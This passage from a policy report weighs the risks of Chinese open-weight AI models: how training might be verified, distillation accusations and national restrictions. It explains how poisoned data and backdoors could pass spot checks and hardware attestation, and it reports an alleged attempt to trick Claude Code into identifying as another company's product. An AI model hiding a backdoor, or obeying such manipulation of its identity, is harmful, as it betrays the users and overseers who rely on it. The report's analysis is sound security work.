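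Spot checks are also poorly suited to finding backdoors. If the run has 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeats 20 chosen at random, a secret addition to one of them has a 98% chance of going undetected. A few hundred poisoned documents might fit into one stretch. If the poisoned documents are in the disclosed data, every stretch will pass, because the developer did train on them.

Srivastava, Arora and Boneh made progress on the rounding problem in a 2024 paper on verifiable training. They got identical results from three types of Nvidia processor by calculating more precisely than necessary and recording how certain numbers should round. DeepSeek-R1 has more than 5,000 times as many weights as their largest model, which had 117 million.

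A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer prove that it ran the stated training on a fixed dataset without showing anyone the data. Kaizen, a system from 2024, produces a proof that can be checked in a fraction of a second. But generating the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image-recognition model with 10 million weights. At that speed, 100,000 steps would take nearly three years. The proof also would not show whether the hidden dataset contained poisoned data.

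The cheapest approach relies on hardware. Some processors contain a secret key from the manufacturer and can sign a statement about the software they are running. If that software also records the hashes of the training data and the finished weights, a developer could show that approved code produced this model from that dataset. The buyer would then rely on the chip maker rather than the developer's word, but the developer could still tamper with the machine because it has physical access to it. In October 2025, researchers extracted signing keys from server processors by tapping their memory with cheap equipment, in an attack called TEE.fail. No leading developer, Chinese or American, seems to have published a hardware-signed record of training a large language model.

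### What fully open models allow

The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, publishes the training data, code, logs and hundreds of checkpoints for its OLMo models. Anyone can repeat the training between two checkpoints for well under 1% of the cost of the whole run. They can also run the training-order test on products that may derive from OLMo.

Open training data are most useful against backdoors once someone suspects one. If a scanner finds that an odd phrase changes OLMo's behaviour, researchers can search the data for the phrase and see which web pages contained it. With Qwen, they would have to ask Alibaba, because its training data are not public.

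The records also show that OLMo 3, a model from an American developer, was trained partly on the output of a Chinese model. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert notes that its recipe used OpenThoughts, a public collection of worked solutions generated by Alibaba's QwQ-32B. Outsiders know this only because both projects published their data.

### The American advisory on distillation

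A much bigger dispute concerns unpublished data. On 8 September 2026, three American agencies accused six Chinese developers of secretly distilling American models, meaning that they trained their own models on the American models' answers. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. It says distillation is at the core of how they develop models and that the Chinese government was probably aware of it.

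According to the agencies, the companies have collected billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. American developers bar users in China from some of these services, so the companies allegedly used resellers known as "transfer stations" and shared premium subscriptions among teams. They also tried to obtain the models' step-by-step reasoning, which is especially useful for training. The advisory accuses MiniMax of trying to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

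The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list the American models each company is said to have used and the skills it wanted. They include no logs, account records or samples of the training data, so readers can't check the claims. According to the advisory, DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. Those two models may have helped train a later version of V3, but they can't have been used to train the original R1. Moonshot's list also includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These problems don't refute the main accusation, but they suggest that someone compiled the lists carelessly.

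Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributes more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It says data attached to the requests matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and the MiniMax campaign fitted that company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

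The counts in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), from September, are much larger. They cover periods of different lengths, so the daily averages, which follow from the totals, are easier to compare:

| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
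| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| Z.ai | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The short periods may have been unusually busy. The totals also include more than training examples, since Z.ai used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up reasoning it had already collected. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips, so it has an interest in the conclusion. The evidence is specific enough to make large-scale copying likely, but outsiders can't verify the counts because only Anthropic can see its logs.

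### The replies

DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the US advisory accusing them of distillation, Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. The Chinese foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to self-reliance. It did not address any of the claims about individual companies, as Stan (2026) points out in *China rejects the US distillation advisory as unfounded accusations and smears*.

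China's commerce ministry had given a fuller answer in July, when the White House first accused Moonshot of copying Claude Fable 5 to make Kimi K3. Its spokesperson said in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026) that the Americans had no evidence and applied a double standard, since many American companies distil Chinese models too. The second point has some support, as Fortune (2026) reports that the American start-up Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. But Kimi K2.5's weights are public, so Thinking Machines didn't need fake accounts to use it.

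The best rebuttal to the claim that K3 learned from Fable is that Fable became public on 1 July, two weeks before K3 came out on 15 July. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, making this point. Lambert also thinks that Fable probably had no effect on K3. Anthropic's September account of Moonshot's campaign says that the requests went mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and doesn't mention Fable. The claim about Fable and K3 therefore looks weak. The advisory also lists earlier Claude models, and the dates don't rebut the claim that Moonshot used those. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman thought it too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT.

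### What copied answers say about a model's origin

A model trained on Claude's answers contains none of Claude's weights, so a lineage test won't link the two, but the copied answers can still leave traces. Lambert explains that some Chinese models' output identifies them as Claude because they were trained to predict Claude's text word by word. Such output is evidence that Claude's text was in the training data. It doesn't show how the developer got the text, which might have come from a reseller or a public dataset.

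It also doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from Claude. Lambert says copied answers help most early on, when a developer teaches the model a new kind of task from about a million examples. A long stage of trial-and-error training follows, and that stage has become more important. The strongest model often isn't the best teacher. If Lambert is right, distillation gives a developer a valuable head start, but the advisory overstates its role by calling it the core of the work. Lambert competes with the Chinese developers and has no obvious reason to flatter them.

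For the Munich company, the main practical concern is safety. Anthropic says that Claude's safeguards don't carry over to models distilled from it, so a copy may be capable in a dangerous field but not refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic also says DeepSeek asked Claude for harmless alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably to use the answers to train its own models to avoid those subjects.

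### Several kinds of national origin

A buyer who asks where a model comes from may be asking about its developer, its base model, its training data, the place where it was trained or the computer that answers the prompt. These can all be in different countries. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, built some versions of R1 on Llama, an American model. Cursor, an American company, built Composer 2 on a Chinese model. Inkling is American but was trained partly on text from a Chinese model. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in data centres in South-East Asia, where they could use Nvidia chips that they couldn't get in China.

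The model that answers may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic alleges that Moonshot passed almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude over ten days and showed users the replies as Kimi's. It says DeepSeek did the same with requests from selected users of coding tools. Some of the requests contained working passwords and companies' internal code. If this is right, people who thought they were sending their data to a Chinese company were also sending it to an American one. 林 (2026) reports in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* that Moonshot declined to comment. DeepSeek did not reply to a request made outside office hours.

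林 points out that to judge Kimi's own ability, a tester has to know which model did the work. A company that tries Kimi through Moonshot's service and then downloads the weights may find its own copy less capable if the service was using another model. Once the weights are on the company's own servers, nobody can quietly swap in another model or forward its customers' records.

Each kind of origin matters for a different concern. The developer's country determines which government can make demands of the developer, while the host's country determines who can access the prompts. A backdoor could come from the base model, the data or any later training. Where the model was trained matters least to a user, because the same data and code would produce much the same weights in Malaysia as in Hangzhou.

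### Closed data and the developer's incentives

Willison argues that the root problem with Chinese open models is their closed training data, a problem they share with most American models. American developers have their own reasons to keep their data private, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* mentions the lawsuits they face from authors, artists and media companies over what they trained on.

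Lambert, whom Willison quotes, sees an opportunity for other freely licensed models and names OLMo, Microsoft's Phi, and the models from IBM and France's Mistral. Any of these would satisfy a customer that refuses Chinese models. But Microsoft and Mistral don't publish their full training data, so a company that replaces Qwen with Phi gets a model from a non-Chinese developer but can't verify any more about its training than it could about Qwen's.

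A developer's incentives matter more when nobody can check the training data. China's National Intelligence Law counts against Alibaba, though Alibaba would also lose many foreign customers if anyone caught it planting a backdoor. Past conduct matters too. If DeepSeek and Moonshot secretly forwarded customers' passwords to another company, that is a reason to distrust their other assurances, and it would be an equally strong reason to distrust a Californian company that did the same.

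Closed data and incentives are therefore largely compatible explanations. A company choosing between Qwen and Phi can't see the training data, so it has to guess at the developers' motives, and nationality can reasonably influence that guess. With OLMo, the company can search the training data and so has less to guess, although OLMo may not be good enough for the job.

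## Government rules and what they reach

Government restrictions on Chinese models vary a lot in which models and uses they cover. Most of the rules in force name DeepSeek, and many of those cover only its app. The broader measures are mostly drafts, bills or reported plans.

The table shows which ways of using a model each measure covers. Derivatives here are models others have made from a Chinese developer's weights.

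| Measure | Status | App | Developer's API | Self-hosted weights | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian privacy order | Issued January 2025 | Yes | Probably | No | No |
| Australian government direction | Issued February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Czech warning | Issued July 2025 | Yes | Yes | Exempt if cut off from DeepSeek | Not mentioned |
| US defence act, section 1532 | Law since December 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
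| Zhipu's Entity List entry | In force since January 2025 | No | Only what users send | No | No |
| US procurement clause, first draft | Draft of March 2026, since revised | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Bill | Yes | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| US disclosure plan | Reported November 2026 | Probably | Probably | Probably | Unclear |

### Privacy orders and European AI law

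On 30 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered the companies behind DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. The companies had told the authority that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on 15 February 2025 at the privacy regulator's request. Existing users could continue using it, and downloads resumed on 28 April. The Berlin commissioner's complaint to Apple and Google that June also concerned only the app.

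Orders like these don't apply to a self-hosted model, because they restrict what the developer does with personal data. If the company in Munich runs R1 on its own servers, DeepSeek receives no customer data that a regulator could order it to stop processing. The regulator can still investigate the Munich company. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, said that a company using someone else's model should check whether the developer broke privacy law in training it. This is hard to check for Qwen or R1, whose training data are secret, but just as hard for most American models.

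The EU's AI Act applies to downloadable models from any country. Since August 2025, anyone who releases a new general-purpose model in the EU has had to publish a summary of its training content. Open-source models are exempt from some of the Act's duties, but not this one. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model takes on the developer's duties for its changes if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power of the original training. Fine-tuning Qwen on customer complaints would use far less than that.

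### Bans on government devices

Taiwan's digital ministry told public bodies and critical infrastructure operators on 31 January 2025 not to use DeepSeek, and Texas banned it from state devices the same day. Australia's Department of Home Affairs followed on 4 February, New York on 10 February and Virginia on 11 February. By 4 April, the Czech cybersecurity agency had found measures against DeepSeek in ten countries and territories, counting the American states as one entry.

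These bans apply to public employees and, in Taiwan, to infrastructure operators, but not to ordinary private companies. It is less clear whether they cover downloaded weights. New York and Virginia aimed their bans at the app. Australia's direction refers to DeepSeek's products, applications and web services, and "products" could include a model running on a department's own server. Most of these governments said their main worry was data leaving the country, which suggests that officials were thinking of the app and gave little thought to self-hosting.

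### The Czech exemption

On 9 July 2025 the Czech government banned some DeepSeek products on state-owned devices, and the national cybersecurity agency, NÚKIB, published a formal warning the next day. NÚKIB's *Warning Regarding Certain Products of the Company DeepSeek* (2025) covers apps, websites, web services and the API on devices that connect to critical infrastructure and other important systems. It does not apply to DeepSeek's open-source language models if the user runs them locally "without the ability to communicate with servers used by" DeepSeek or its affiliates.

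This almost exactly describes a model running on the company's own servers behind a firewall. CSIRT-MU's *Warning*, from the security team at Masaryk University in Brno, adds that a local model can still send web requests unless someone blocks them. The software around the model actually sends the requests, but the advice to block them is right.

The exemption is poorly worded. It covers only models whose "entire source code" is public and open to analysis. DeepSeek publishes its weights and some code, but not its training data, and nobody can read weights as source code. Taken literally, the exemption might not cover any of DeepSeek's models, which can't be what the agency intended. It is also unclear whether "locally" includes a copy hosted in Frankfurt by an American cloud company.

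The exemption fits the agency's reasons, which are mostly about data. According to NÚKIB, the app stores in China everything users type, sends some device data unencrypted and uses an outdated encryption method. A partner of the agency also found the app sending data to servers in Russia managed by Taobao, an Alibaba business. A local copy of the model does none of this. It keeps DeepSeek's censorship, which the agency mentions as background but says is not part of the justification for the warning.

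One of the agency's legal arguments could also apply to downloaded models, though the agency doesn't discuss that case. Under Chinese rules from 2021, technology manufacturers must report security vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days, and the ministry passes the reports to the Ministry of State Security. The manufacturers are not allowed to tell foreign organisations about the vulnerabilities. If the rules cover AI models, DeepSeek might have to tell the Chinese state about a weakness in R1 and keep it from the company in Munich.

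The warning has less legal force than a ban. According to NÚKIB's guide to it, *Metodický materiál k varování ze dne 10. července 2025* (2025), operators of critical infrastructure, essential services and important information systems must include the threat in their risk analysis and respond to it. Digital service providers should also take it into account, because EU rules require them to analyse risks and manage their suppliers. Organisations with no security duties under the Czech cybersecurity law, and the general public, can decide for themselves. The guide doesn't apply to public bodies covered by the government's device ban, which takes precedence over the warning. A Czech ministry therefore cannot simply rely on the exemption for local models.

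### The American defence act

The clearest law against self-hosting a Chinese model is section 1532 of the US defence authorisation act for 2026, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025. The section, reproduced in AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices. That term includes "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". It also covers AI from DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, and from any entity that High-Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least a 20% stake.

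The restriction depends on who developed the model, regardless of where it runs. A Pentagon office may not run R1 even on a server with no internet connection. The defence secretary can grant waivers case by case, for example for research, security testing or mission-critical work.

Section 1532 of the act only requires the secretary to "consider" guidance against other developers that are based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, controlled from those countries or on certain US government lists. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* obscures this by describing the section as also banning systems from those four countries, and Legis1, a site that tracks legislation, gives a similar account. Z.ai meets at least two of the criteria, since it is based in Beijing and is on the Entity List. Its models,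 like Alibaba's and Moonshot's, become illegal at the Pentagon under this section only if the secretary decides that they are a risk and issues the guidance. A Reuters report from 18 November 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*, says US officials had "stopped short" of restricting Chinese AI companies, so the secretary has probably made little use of this power.

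Contractors may not use DeepSeek's models in performing a Pentagon contract. A contractor's marketing department could apparently still use R1 for unrelated work. The ban applies whether or not the contractor knows it is using DeepSeek, so a firm could break it if one of its software suppliers calls DeepSeek's API. The law firm Freshfields advises that contractors will have to check the origins and ownership of the AI they use.

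Derivatives are the biggest gap in the definition. The act doesn't define "successor", which most naturally means DeepSeek's own later models, and it doesn't mention fine-tuning, merging or distillation. It clearly covers DeepSeek's small versions of R1 based on Llama, because DeepSeek developed them, although the base model is American. Whether the act covers R1 1776 is less clear. The American company Perplexity made that model in February 2025 by training R1 to answer questions that the original censors. DeepSeek did nearly all the training, so a cautious contractor would treat the model as covered, but Perplexity could argue that it was the developer.

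Nvidia's OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, from July 2025, are even harder to classify. Nvidia made them by training Alibaba's Qwen models on answers generated by DeepSeek's R1. Because DeepSeek did not develop the resulting models, section 1532 probably allows them unless the secretary acts against Alibaba.

A separate provision, section 6604, directs American intelligence agencies to remove DeepSeek from their systems, according to Legis1. The next defence act was still unfinished in autumn 2026. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares a version passed by the full House with one passed by a Senate committee. Congress is also interested in using open-weight models. An item in the House Armed Services Committee's amendments for 2027 directs the Pentagon to brief the committee on its use of such models and its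 plans to adopt more.

### Rules for other US agencies

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for much of the US government, proposed a far broader definition in March 2026. Its draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines American AI systems as those "developed and produced in the United States" and would have banned foreign systems from work on GSA contracts. The part that matters most for derivatives is a ban on "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", quoted in *AI for GSA Contractors*, a guide by the law firm Jenner & Block.

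Under that wording, a contractor could not use a self-hosted Qwen model. Nvidia's Qwen-based models would probably be illegal too, because Alibaba developed most of what is in them. Anything from France's Mistral would probably also be illegal, because the draft did not distinguish between China and allies.

The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), which represents contractors, objected to the restriction on foreign components. It also suggested that the clause exclude AI that happens to be part of an ordinary commercial tool, as distinct from AI that directly produces what the government is paying for. The restriction would be hard to follow in practice because a contractor's word processor, email filter and accounting program may each contain several models, and the contractor usually has no way to find out who trained them.

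GSA published a revised proposal for its AI contract clause on 17 June 2026, after what Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) calls "substantial pushback from industry". The clause would apply to language models that contractors use to process government data, as Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) explains.

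Members of Congress introduced the No Adversarial AI Act in June 2025. Representative Krishnamoorthi tried to attach it to that year's defence bill through *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–8*. His text gives a federal council 60 days to list AI "produced or developed by a foreign adversary", and the White House budget office 180 days to publish the list. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI*, the Senate version gives agencies 90 days to "review and consider" removing AI provided by listed entities, with exceptions similar to the Pentagon's.

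The difference between "developed" and "provided" matters for self-hosting. DeepSeek developed R1, but Microsoft provides any copy it hosts. If the final law covered only AI that a Chinese company provides, an agency might be able to keep using R1 through an American host.

For now, some agencies have few limits on using Chinese models. Reuters reported in September 2026 that a US government website was using an Alibaba model to let people search proposed federal regulations.

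### What the Entity List forbids

Z.ai's place on the US Entity List restricts what people may send to the company, but does not bar Americans from using its GLM models. The Commerce Department added the company, under its old name Zhipu, in January 2025, saying that its research helped to modernise China's military. Nobody, inside or outside the United States, may supply it with American goods, software or technology without a licence.

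The listing doesn't forbid downloading GLM-5.2, because a download moves files in the other direction. It also doesn't forbid running the model, altering it or selling a product built on it. Publishing improvements for everyone is normally allowed too, because US export rules mostly don't apply to published software.

Sending Z.ai private technical information could violate US export rules, which cover technology as well as goods. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) quotes the legal definition of technology, which includes information "necessary for the development, production or use" of a product. If an engineer in Munich pasted an American supplier's unpublished drawings into Z.ai's hosted service, that could be an illegal export to a listed company. Pasting the same drawings into a self-hosted GLM model sends Z.ai nothing, so self-hosting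 is legally safer in this respect.

Export controls can also apply to models themselves, but so far the United States has used them on American ones. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give foreigners access to Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic could not immediately check every user's nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. The controls ended within weeks. An order could not have switched off a model whose weights people had already downloaded.

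### Powers to block foreign technology

The US government may already have the power to block downloads of Chinese models. Executive Order 13873, from May 2019, lets the commerce secretary block transactions in information technology from companies under the jurisdiction of a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China. The order defines transactions to include acquiring, importing, installing and using the technology, so on its face it covers a company that downloads Qwen and runs it. To block this, the secretary would have to find that it posed an undue or unacceptable risk.

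The Commerce Department has used the power sparingly. In June 2024 it banned the Russian security firm Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software in the United States and, starting that September, from updating installed copies. It did not punish people who kept using the software. In January 2025 it restricted Chinese software in internet-connected cars but exempted open-source software whose human-readable source code is fully available. If the department applied the same exception to AI, open-weight models probably would not qualify, because their weights are not human-readable.

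The order is also limited by the emergency-powers law it relies on, which does not let the president restrict the import of "informational materials", such as books, films and recordings, in any format. In 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exception when they blocked orders against TikTok. A company could argue that published model weights are informational materials too. The government would reply that a model is a working tool. No court seems to have decided the question.

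Financial sanctions are another option. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July 2026 that the government could sanction Chinese AI companies found to have stolen American technology through distillation, according to Reuters. Sanctions would go much further than the Entity List because they usually bar Americans from receiving goods or services from the sanctioned company, as well as from providing them. It is unclear whether a free download counts as receiving goods or services, and the same exception for informational materials might apply. Most large companies would probably stop using the models without waiting for a court to decide.

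### The disclosure plan

Reuters reported on 18 November 2026 that the Trump administration had also considered a milder measure, which would require American companies to state on their websites that they use Chinese AI models. Three people told Reuters that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed the idea. The requirement would be meant to discourage companies from using the models while avoiding new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. According to Cooper (2026) at Engadget, CNBC had reported in July that officials wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI, so the disclosure requirement looks like a retreat.

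The plan was only under discussion at the time of the report. Reuters could not determine whether it was gaining support or would become a formal rule, and the White House and Treasury did not comment.

The rule would affect companies such as Airbnb, which uses Qwen in its customer service agent. Airbnb told Reuters that it ran mostly on American models and used a few Chinese ones only through approved American hosts, "keeping data and operations separate and protected". Under the plan as reported, it would still have to disclose the Chinese models. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the plan and argued that risks remain even when companies run the models on their own infrastructure.

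A disclosure rule, like a ban, would have to define what counts as a Chinese model. Composer 2, a model from the American company Cursor, is built on the Chinese model Kimi. If a bank's programmers use Cursor, the rule might require disclosure from the bank, only from Cursor, or from neither. A rule that covered every derivative would put the notice on so many websites that customers would probably stop noticing it. But if the rule covered only models with a Chinese name, a company could avoid it by using a renamed version.

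The rule would also depend on companies knowing which models their suppliers use. A buyer can run a lineage test on a supplier's product, but without the weights the result is only an indication of which model it uses, so most companies would have to ask their suppliers and publish the answer.

### Governments that host or build on Chinese models

Some governments with the same privacy worries have decided to run the models themselves. On 30 January 2025 India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that India would host DeepSeek's models on Indian servers to address privacy concerns. A day earlier, the finance ministry had told its staff not to use DeepSeek or the American service ChatGPT on office devices because of the risk to confidential documents. The two decisions are consistent, since both were meant to keep Indian data from reaching foreign companies.

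Singapore was more interested in language coverage. In November 2025 its national AI programme released a version of its SEA-LION model built on Qwen3, after using Google's and Meta's models for earlier versions. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on 119 languages and dialects, which made it a good base for a model meant to work in Indonesian, Thai and other regional languages. The programme then trained it further on text from the region. A definition like the one in GSA's March draft would exclude the result from American contracts on two grounds, because both the base model and the finished model are foreign.

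Malaysia's case shows that hardware can cause more trouble than the model. On 19 May 2025 the deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced a national AI system that would run DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips, and presented it as a way for Malaysia to control its own AI. Less than a week earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using those chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules. Teo's office withdrew the remarks the next day, and the trade ministry described the project as a private one. The US warning did not mention DeepSeek's weights, which Malaysia could have run legally on other chips.

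### China's rules

China also restricts foreign models, but mainly those offered as services. Its 2023 measures on generative AI let the internet regulator have foreign services blocked if they break Chinese law. The measures also require public services that could influence opinion to register with the authorities. They don't apply to a company that uses a model only internally, so a Chinese firm can download Llama and run it on its own servers. The Next Web reported that Chinese authorities have also warned about American AI. In both countries, officials' warnings are broader than the law on downloaded weights.

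Beijing may also restrict what its own developers publish. *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, cites a 7 July Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its AI models. According to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*, the commerce ministry had been leading private talks since June with companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu. The options ranged from simple registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China. At that point, the government had made no decision and issued no regulation.

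In August, Cheung and Wang (2026) wrote in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that the Chinese government was moving towards a tiered system. Developers could release basic models freely, the most advanced models would need a security review, and the most sensitive would be for domestic use only. They also think China has good reasons to keep publishing models, since open release helps make up for its shortage of computing power. Such controls would affect future versions of Qwen, but not copies that people have already downloaded.

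### Enforcing a ban on files people already have

The US government could go further and ban all use of Chinese weights, including copies already on private servers. In *Where the Weight Lies*, Tridgell, Sharma and Meyers (2026) ask whether anyone could implement a ban on open-weight models. Parts of such a ban would be easy to implement. Hugging Face, an American company, would have to delete the official Qwen and DeepSeek pages if ordered to. Microsoft, Amazon and the other large cloud companies would stop offering the models. Most big companies would comply because their lawyers would insist on it.

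Copies of a model would remain in use after a government banned it. The full DeepSeek-R1 model fits on a portable drive, and people could still get the files from ModelScope in China, from file-sharing networks or from each other. A self-hosted model sends its developer nothing, so monitoring traffic to China would not reveal who was running one. Inspectors would have to search companies' disks or rely on employees to report that their company was using the model.

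Even with access to the disks, the inspector would have to recognise the model. A list of banned hashes would catch only exact copies, and derivatives are the larger problem. In March 2026, Luong counted more than 100,000 public derivatives of Qwen alone, and private ones would add to that number. Comparing weights can reliably identify most derivatives. An inspector who could only put questions to a product would sometimes accuse the wrong company, so a law that imposed fines or prison sentences would need stronger evidence.

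Legislators would also have to decide how closely a model must be related to a Chinese one for a ban to cover it. A merged model might take a tenth of its weights from Qwen. OLMo 3 contains none of Qwen's weights but was trained partly on text generated by a Qwen model. A ban broad enough to include OLMo 3 would cover a good deal of American research, while one limited to unaltered copies would be easy to evade.

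Senator Josh Hawley's Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, introduced in January 2025, would prohibit importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, with no exception for free downloads. Violators would face the penalties in export-control law, which allows up to 20 years in prison. Congress has not passed the bill.

A general ban would also face a free-speech challenge in the United States. In 2000 a federal appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects computer source code, because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1965 that Americans have a right to receive political material from abroad, including communist propaganda. A researcher who wanted to study Qwen could cite both cases. The government could answer that people don't read weights or use them to express ideas,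 so the reasoning about source code doesn't apply to weights.

The government's best precedent is the Supreme Court's January 2025 decision to uphold the law forcing TikTok's sale. But the court relied on TikTok's collection of data from 170 million American users, and declined to rest its decision on the fear that China might manipulate what they saw. That reasoning would support a ban on DeepSeek's app much better than a ban on self-hosted weights, which collect no data for DeepSeek. To defend a ban that included the weights, the government would need evidence of some other danger, such as a backdoor.

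Procurement rules avoid most of these difficulties. The government can choose what it buys, and it can make contractors certify that they don't use a banned model. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly lies can owe three times the government's losses, and an employee who reports the lie can receive a share of the money recovered. The government therefore doesn't have to search servers, but a contractor that doesn't know its supplier's product is built on a banned model will still sign.

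A Commerce Department ban like the one on Kaspersky would stop sales and updates but let existing users keep running the software. That worked reasonably well for antivirus software, which quickly becomes useless when it can't recognise new viruses. But a language model keeps working as before without updates, and a company that uses one only to sort invoices might not need a replacement for years.

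## Arguments for and against excluding models by origin

A government that excludes Chinese models would protect some users but take away models that many people have good reasons to choose. Whether exclusion is worth it depends on how much those people would lose and whether milder measures would work as well.

### What users would lose

Low price is the benefit of Chinese models that people mention most. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI testing institute, UK AISI, compared Chinese models with slightly older American models that were about as good at hacking. On tasks that both models in a pair solved every time, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28, compared with $12.50 for Opus 4.5.

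These figures use the prices developers advertise for their own services, so the $0.28 is the price of sending prompts to DeepSeek. A company that self-hosts pays for a server instead. Thomas estimates that renting one with eight high-end processors costs $11,680 a month. At that price, the company would have to run about 770 such tasks a month to bring the cost below $15.17 each.

The saving also depends on which American model the company would otherwise use. CAISI (2026) compared V4 Pro with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model it found that was about as capable and not much more expensive per token. V4 Pro cost less on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. A company can therefore save a lot by replacing a top Claude model with DeepSeek's service, but it may save nothing if it could have used a small OpenAI model instead.

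GPT-5.4 mini is closed, however, and many companies want a model's weights so they can retrain it on their own work and keep their prompts on their own machines. UK AISI adds that once a company is running a model itself, the provider can't change or withdraw it.

Customers outside the United States have a particular reason to value that. When the Commerce Department's order of June 2026 led Anthropic to switch off its two best models, anyone who relied on them needed another supplier, but a company running Qwen on its own server could carry on. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the department's stated reason was a possible jailbreak of the models' hacking safeguards. The government soon lifted the restrictions, according to AEI, a Washington think tank, but customers could not have known at first that it would.

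Researchers also need model weights. UK AISI's Model Transparency team uses them for safety research, and many of the studies of backdoors and censorship described earlier used Qwen models. A ban without an exception for research would stop American scientists from examining the models their government is worried about.

Technology companies defended open weights in a public letter in July 2026. According to CEPA, another think tank, they argued that closed models can also fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. Some of the industry has a commercial interest in the outcome of this debate. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, dismissed concerns about Chinese models in an interview quoted in Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), and Nvidia sells processors used to run them.

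### The House chairmen's report

*Beijing's AI Playbook* makes the fullest case for restriction. Andrew Garbarino, Republican chairman of the US House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, published it on 20 November 2026. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), they began their inquiry in April with letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, and added DoorDash in July. All three companies provided documents and briefed the committees' staff.

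Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. DoorDash approved and deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. Anysphere's Composer 2 uses a Moonshot base model.

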